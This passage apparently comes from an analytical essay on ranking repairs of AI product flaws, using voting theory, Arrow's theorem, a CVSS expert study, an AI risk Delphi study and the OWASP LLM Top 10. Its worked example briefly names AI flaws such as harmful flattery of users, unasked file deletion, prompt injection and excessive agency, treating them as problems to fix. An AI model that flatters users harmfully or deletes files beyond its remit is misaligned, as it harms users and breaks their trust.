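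Severity and exploitability are properties of a flaw, but fix cost is a property of the fix, so a single flaw often has no fix cost to use in a three-criterion ranking.

### Ranking fixes

One alternative is to rank fixes instead of flaws, since a training run has a cost even if its individual effects don't have separate costs. The table ranks the possible fixes in the example by points removed per day.

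| Fix | Engineer-days | Points removed | Points per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repair system prompt disclosure | 2 | 18 | 9.00 |
| Joint training run for the leak and flattery | 70 | 132 | 1.89 |
| Repair file deletion | 20 | 35 | 1.75 |
| Repair flattery alone | 40 | 60 | 1.50 |
| Repair the leak alone | 60 | 72 | 1.20 |
| Repair image mislabelling | 25 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Repair the biological jailbreak | 90 | 30 | 0.33 |

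With 100 days, a team that works down this list makes the first three repairs, which together form the 185-point plan. It would also make sense to run a Pareto comparison of fixes, with engineer-days, lost usefulness and the risk removed from each flaw as separate criteria. The joint run would not dominate the separate repair for flattery, because it takes longer, but a manager could see what the additional 30 days would achieve.

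The reply is right about costs, but it creates a similar problem for benefits. Once the company has completed the joint run, repairing the leak and the flattery separately adds no benefit, although those repairs are still fourth and fifth on the list.

Comparing whole sets of fixes avoids both problems. If fixes work independently, a set removes

Σⱼ *v*ⱼ × [1 − Πₖ (1 − *r*ₖⱼ)]

points, where *v*ⱼ is the value of removing flaw *j* completely, *r*ₖⱼ is the share of its risk that fix *k* removes, and the product covers all fixes in the set. For two independent filters that each block 60% of prompt injections, the bracket comes to 84%, as before. A negative *r* means that a fix makes a flaw worse, and a new flaw needs a separate deduction. With seven possible fixes, an optimiser has only 128 sets to check.

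The method requires more information than a table of flaws does. With seven fixes and six flaws, the developer has to estimate 42 shares, compared with six fix costs before. Many of the shares will be close to zero. For example, a confirmation prompt for deleting files has no effect on biological jailbreaks. The developer can't safely assume zero for training runs, so it has to test for all six flaws after a small trial before it commits the full 70 days.

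## Whose priorities count when there is no shared objective?

Even perfect estimates of how much work each fix takes and what it would prevent would not settle which flaw to fix first if the people involved disagree about what matters. Two engineers may both want to prevent as much harm as possible but differ on whether leaked emails are worse than deleted files. Better evidence or a good argument can bring them closer. A developer and its users have a deeper conflict, because the developer must spend 40 engineer-days to repair harmful flattery, while users bear the harm if it isn't repaired. They could agree on every number in the six-flaw table and still want different flaws fixed first.

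### Twelve experts and 66 types of vulnerability

Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) measured how much people in software security disagree when they share a goal. For *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, they asked 12 members of the group that maintains CVSS to rank 66 types of vulnerability by severity. Each type is one combination of CVSS inputs, and together they cover 90% of the vulnerabilities in NIST's database that had version 3.1 scores.

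A program showed each expert two types at a time and offered five answers, from "much less than" through "equal" to "much greater than". It sorted the types as the expert answered, so nobody had to compare all 2,145 possible pairs. The experts took 3.5 hours on average.

On average, two experts disagreed about 22.5% of the pairs. They gave opposite answers on 14.4% of the pairs, and on the other 8.1% only one of them considered the two types equally severe.

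Part of this disagreement was carelessness or indecision. One expert had used the scale backwards, which the researchers noticed because the answers conflicted with those of the others on 82% of pairs. After they reversed the answers, the figure fell to 26%. The expert with the most unusual answers offered to repeat the exercise, and the second attempt differed from the first on 27.9% of pairs, which is more than two experts usually differed from each other.

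Mell and colleagues merged the 12 orders with a voting rule:

1. For each pair of types, count how many experts consider the first more severe, less severe or equally severe.
2. Cancel opposed votes against each other, and turn each cancelled pair of votes into one vote for "equal". If four experts favour each side and two consider the types equal, the result is six votes for "equal".
3. Sort the resulting judgements by the number of votes behind them, and add them to a common order one by one, strongest first.
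4. Drop any judgement that would create a cycle. If the order already has A above B and B above C, a weaker judgement that C is above A has to go.

The last step eliminated 130 of the 2,145 judgements, or 6.1%. The merged order has 16 levels of severity.

The researchers then found the scores closest to CVSS 3.1's that fit the merged order, with a minimum gap wherever the experts had judged one type much more severe than another. The real CVSS scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. Only one of the 66 types was in the wrong severity band, with a score of 6.8 ("Medium") instead of 7.2 ("High").

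The result validates CVSS as a summary of its maintainers' opinions. A team that wants to know how these experts would order two common types of vulnerability can use the equation instead of asking them, even though nobody can justify its constants individually. But nobody compared the merged order with the damage attacks have done. Although the judges had instructions to ignore the existing scores, they knew the system well as members of the CVSS group. Another 2,430 types remain untested. Mell and colleagues also defend the scores only for ordering vulnerabilities, so the small distance of 0.13 does not justify adding scores together, which budget methods do.

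The distances shrank as the number of experts grew, then levelled off. Merging rankings works well when people share a goal, because their individual mistakes tend to cancel out, but it doesn't remove conflicts of interest. If eight of ten judges work for the developer, the merged ranking will lean towards the developer's interests, and asking 100 people in the same proportion won't change that.

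### When the developer pays and others are harmed

Suppose an engineer-day costs the company $1,000, so that repairing harmful flattery costs $40,000. The repair would save the company $15,000 in complaints and lost customers, and it would spare users harm that they value at $200,000. The company and its users together would gain $175,000, but the company itself would lose $25,000, so it will not make the repair if it considers only its own finances.

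Pareto methods don't resolve this conflict. If the criteria are the two parties' interests, neither option dominates, because repairing the flaw is better for users and leaving it is better for the company. Comparing the options this way therefore gives whoever benefits from the present situation something close to a veto. Both sides would gain if users paid the company $30,000 for the repair, but thousands of users who may not know about the flaw can hardly negotiate such a deal. Negotiating would be even harder for the potential victims of the biological jailbreak, who may never have heard of the product.

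A law could change the company's calculation by requiring it to compensate users for half of the harm. The repair would then save the company $115,000 and cost $40,000. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* discusses liability as one way to make developers bear costs that now fall on others, along with regulation, mandatory insurance and transparency rules. The 272 experts in the study considered users and other affected people the most vulnerable to nearly all of 24 AI risks, but gave most of the responsibility for addressing them to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. According to the study, a developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, while the benefits go to society.

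The experts also rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable, since developers face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. A developer therefore has some reason to fix flaws that hurt other people, but usually less reason than those people have.

### A vote that goes in circles

Even inside one company, teams with different responsibilities may rank the same flaws differently:

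| Team | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Mailbox leak | Biological jailbreak | Harmful flattery |
| Misuse | Biological jailbreak | Harmful flattery | Mailbox leak |
| User well-being | Harmful flattery | Mailbox leak | Biological jailbreak |

All three rankings are defensible. The misuse team puts the leak last because it expects an approval step to contain most of the damage. The well-being team puts the jailbreak last because hardly anyone can make it work.

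If the company decides by majority, the leak beats the jailbreak by two votes to one, the jailbreak beats flattery by two to one, and flattery beats the leak by two to one. No flaw beats both of the others. A manager who puts two flaws to a vote, and then the winner against the third, can choose the result by choosing the order, because the third flaw always wins.

The merging rule from the CVSS study would produce an order, but the order would depend, oddly, on which flaw is most common. All three majorities are equally strong, so the rule would use its last tie-breaker, which gives priority to pairs that include the most common type. If flattery is the most common of the three flaws, the rule would accept "jailbreak above flattery" and "flattery above leak", then drop "leak above jailbreak", which would put the biological jailbreak first.

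This cycle could not arise if the teams agreed on the scores in the six-flaw table and disagreed only about the weights. The leak scores 8 on severity, 9 on exploitability and 4 on ease of fixing (10 minus a tenth of the engineer-days). The jailbreak and flattery average 8, 6.5 and 3.5. The leak matches or beats those averages on every criterion, so no weighted sum can put it below both of the other flaws. But in a cycle some team must rank the leak last, because any two majorities among three teams share at least one team. The misuse team, which ranks it last here, must therefore disagree about the facts or care about something the table leaves out.

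Differences in weights can still produce a cycle among other flaws. Grisci and colleagues describe this problem by treating metrics as voters, and the six-flaw table contains an example. Harmful flattery beats the mailbox leak on exploitability and fix cost, the leak beats file deletion on severity and exploitability, and file deletion beats flattery on severity and fix cost. If three managers each cared about a different column, their majority votes between pairs of these flaws would form a cycle, even if they all accepted every number.

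### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule based on rankings can avoid every problem of this sort. The theorem applies when at least two people (and a finite number of them) rank at least three options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes the conditions that Arrow imposed on a procedure for combining their rankings:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
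- **Social ordering.** The result always ranks all the options, possibly with ties, and never contains a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's order of two options depends only on how the individuals order those two.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no individual whose strict preferences always become the group's.

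Every method of combining rankings fails at least one of the five conditions, and one can often tell which.

Majority voting can fail to produce a social ordering, as the three teams found. The Borda count, which adds up each flaw's positions, violates independence. With the three criteria as voters, it put four of the six flaws in joint first place. If the company removes one of the four, system prompt disclosure, file deletion comes first alone with seven points, ahead of the leak and flattery with eight each, even though the order of those three flaws on each criterion hasn't changed. The merging rule for CVSS also violates independence, because it may drop a judgement about two types to keep stronger judgements about others.

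Dominance satisfies every condition except the requirement of a social ordering, because it leaves most pairs unranked. Pareto tiers restore a complete order but violate independence, which is why image mislabelling rises a tier when engineers repair file deletion. The theorem explains this difficulty with Pareto ranking, which might otherwise look like a defect of one algorithm.

Arrow's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every possible combination of rankings, but a particular company may never have a combination that causes trouble. Some of the conditions also matter less when the voters are criteria. A human dictator is objectionable because other people have a claim to be heard, which criteria such as exploitability do not have. A company could order flaws by severity and use the other criteria only to break ties. This makes severity a "dictator" in Arrow's sense and meets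 the other four conditions. The theorem cannot settle whether this is a good policy, because that depends on how much harm the company would prevent by paying more attention to exploitability.

### Scores need a common scale

Arrow's theorem applies to procedures that use only rankings, and rankings omit how strongly people feel. *Ordinal Ranking with Intensity of Preference* gives the example of a committee in which six members find one candidate much better than another, while four find the other slightly better. The rankings show only a six-to-four split, which would be the same if the six had a slight preference and the four a strong one.

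If the three teams give each flaw a score from 0 to 10, the cycle disappears:

| Team | Mailbox leak | Biological jailbreak | Harmful flattery |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Security | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Misuse | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| User well-being | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| **Total** | **16** | **18** | **14** |

The rankings are the same as before, but the jailbreak now wins because the misuse team rates it as far worse than anything else. According to Wikipedia's *Arrow's impossibility theorem*, Arrow first dismissed such ratings as meaningless but later called this a mistake and accepted that rules based on them can avoid the theorem.

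The total depends on the teams using a common scale. If the misuse team's scores are twice as high as the other teams would give for the same danger, the company should halve them. The leak then has 15 points and the jailbreak 13. Each team still ranks the flaws in the same order, and the company cannot tell from the scores alone whether the correction is right. The teams have to agree on what each score means, for example by describing a typical flaw for each one.

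Teams also have a reason to exaggerate. Any team can move its top priority up the ranking by giving it 10 and the others 0, and if all three teams do this, the result is a three-way tie. Published descriptions of what each score means make exaggeration easier to spot, but they are hard to write when the harms are as different as death, lost privacy and bad advice.

### A common order of AI risks

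*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* tried to build such a scale for 24 broad risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see the others' answers, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they considered each level over the next five years.

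A risk counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or lasting damage to democracy on a global scale. The researchers concede that these may not be equivalent, since the harm from an authoritarian regime that nobody can remove might be closer to that of 100 million deaths than one million. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already cost more than that each year. The "severe" level still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fell between the two levels. The scale also left out harm to animals and AI systems. The researchers suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on a scale.

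If nobody took additional measures against AI risks, the experts expected the following five to do the most harm:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
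| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

These averages are too close to rank the top five against each other. The chances of catastrophe differ more, but they are uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities starts at 16.9%, so it overlaps with the one for false information, which ends at 18.1%.

The ranking also depended on the question asked. When all the experts could pick the three risks that worried them most, no risk appeared in more than 26.8% of the answers. The risk of overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth by this measure but twentieth by severity. One possible reason is that experts rated severity only in areas they knew well, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. The ratings of two risks may therefore come from different people with different standards, like the scores of the three teams. Experts may also be especially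 worried about their own field.

The study is more useful for showing where experts disagree, and why. It describes disagreements about who is vulnerable as mostly factual, so better evidence could resolve them. Disagreements about who is responsible are mostly about values, such as how much blame a supplier of computing power deserves for what its customers do. More data wouldn't settle those, although a law or a contract could.

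In any case, an AI developer couldn't use the results to decide what order to fix flaws in, because the risks are much broader than flaws. "Weapons and cyberattacks", for instance, covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and an individual's misuse of a chatbot.

### Votes and incidents in the OWASP list

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of security risks in products built on large language models, is closer to a developer's problem. For the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) tested the ranking its community voted for against thousands of real incidents. Its announcement doesn't give the weights, but ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that the vote counted for three quarters of the total and the incident data for one quarter. The project's leaders reportedly wanted the data to move risks up or down without letting one unusual year override practitioners' judgement.

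Such weights can decide the order. On a scale from 0 to 10, a risk that scores 10 in the vote and 0 on incidents would total 7.5, ahead of a risk that scores 6 in the vote and 10 on incidents, which would total 7. With equal weights, the second risk would rank higher, with 8 points to the first risk's 5.

Prompt injection came first in 2026. It would not have made the top ten if OWASP had used only the incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP explains that companies work hard to stop injections, so few successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but it makes the vote hard to refute. If a low incident count can be attributed to companies' defences, no count could show that practitioners overrate a risk they already fear. The explanation also concerns how dangerous injections would be without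 existing defences, whereas a company deciding what to repair next needs to know how dangerous they still are with those defences in place.

By contrast, practitioners ranked misinformation low, but it was common in the incident data, and it rose from ninth place to seventh. The voters were security specialists, whose work mostly concerns attackers, and misinformation often hurts people even when there is no attacker. Incident data can give some weight to people who have no vote, if somebody reports what happened to them.

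The weights hardly matter where the vote and the incidents agree. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says the clearest case of agreement is excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. It rose from sixth place to third. File deletion in the six-flaw example would probably fall under this heading.

The list can't settle the dispute between the three teams. Infosecurity Magazine describes prompt injection as any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend. That definition covers both the mailbox leak and the biological jailbreak, so they would share first place. The list has no obvious entry for harmful flattery.

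### Agreeing on part of the weights

People who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on which criterion matters more. Kirkwood and Sarin (1985), in *Ranking with Partial Information*, showed how to determine which pairs of options can be ranked from that agreement alone. They applied the method to materials for containing nuclear waste.

Suppose the company, its users and a regulator all agree that severity should count at least as much as exploitability, and exploitability at least as much as low fix cost. Infinitely many sets of weights satisfy this, but it is enough to test three. Any permitted weights (*w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃) are a mixture of (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), in the proportions *w*₁ − *w*₂, 2(*w*₂ − *w*₃) and 3*w*₃. For example, the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are 30% of the first set, 40% of the second and 30% of the third. A flaw that scores higher than another under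 all three sets therefore scores higher under every permitted set.

| Flaw | (1, 0, 0) | (½, ½, 0) | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mailbox leak | 8.00 | 8.50 | 7.00 |
| Biological jailbreak | 10.00 | 6.50 | 4.67 |
| Harmful flattery | 6.00 | 8.00 | 7.33 |
| File deletion | 7.00 | 6.00 | 6.67 |
| System prompt disclosure | 2.00 | 5.50 | 6.93 |
| Image mislabelling | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5.50 |

This settles six of the 15 pairs, compared with one under dominance. Dominance settled the same six when it ignored fix cost, but here fix cost still counts.

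With the agreement, only the leak, the jailbreak and flattery can come first, and each ranks first in one column of the table. If all the permitted weights were equally likely, the leak would come first in 71% of cases, the jailbreak in 23% and flattery in 6%. Without the agreement, system prompt disclosure came first more often than any other flaw.

The parties can also see what they still have to discuss. If they ignore fix cost, the jailbreak ranks above the leak only when severity has more than three times the weight of exploitability. Flattery ranks above the leak only when all three weights are nearly equal. A regulator who cares mostly about mass death and a company that cares mostly about everyday attacks would still disagree about first place, but they could start on the repairs whose order they both accept.

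The party that pays for repairs has the most reason to reject the agreement. A company that gave severity a weight of 0.2 and exploitability and fix cost 0.4 each would put system prompt disclosure first, because it takes only two days to fix. To sign the agreement, the company would have to give up those weights.

The parties also have to agree on how many engineer-days equal one point on the fix-cost scale. Under equal weights, the leak only just beats disclosure, and if repairing the leak took more than 62 days instead of 60, the order of those two flaws would be unsettled again. If a point stood for 20 engineer-days instead of ten, the same agreement would settle nine pairs, and flattery could at best tie with the leak for first place.
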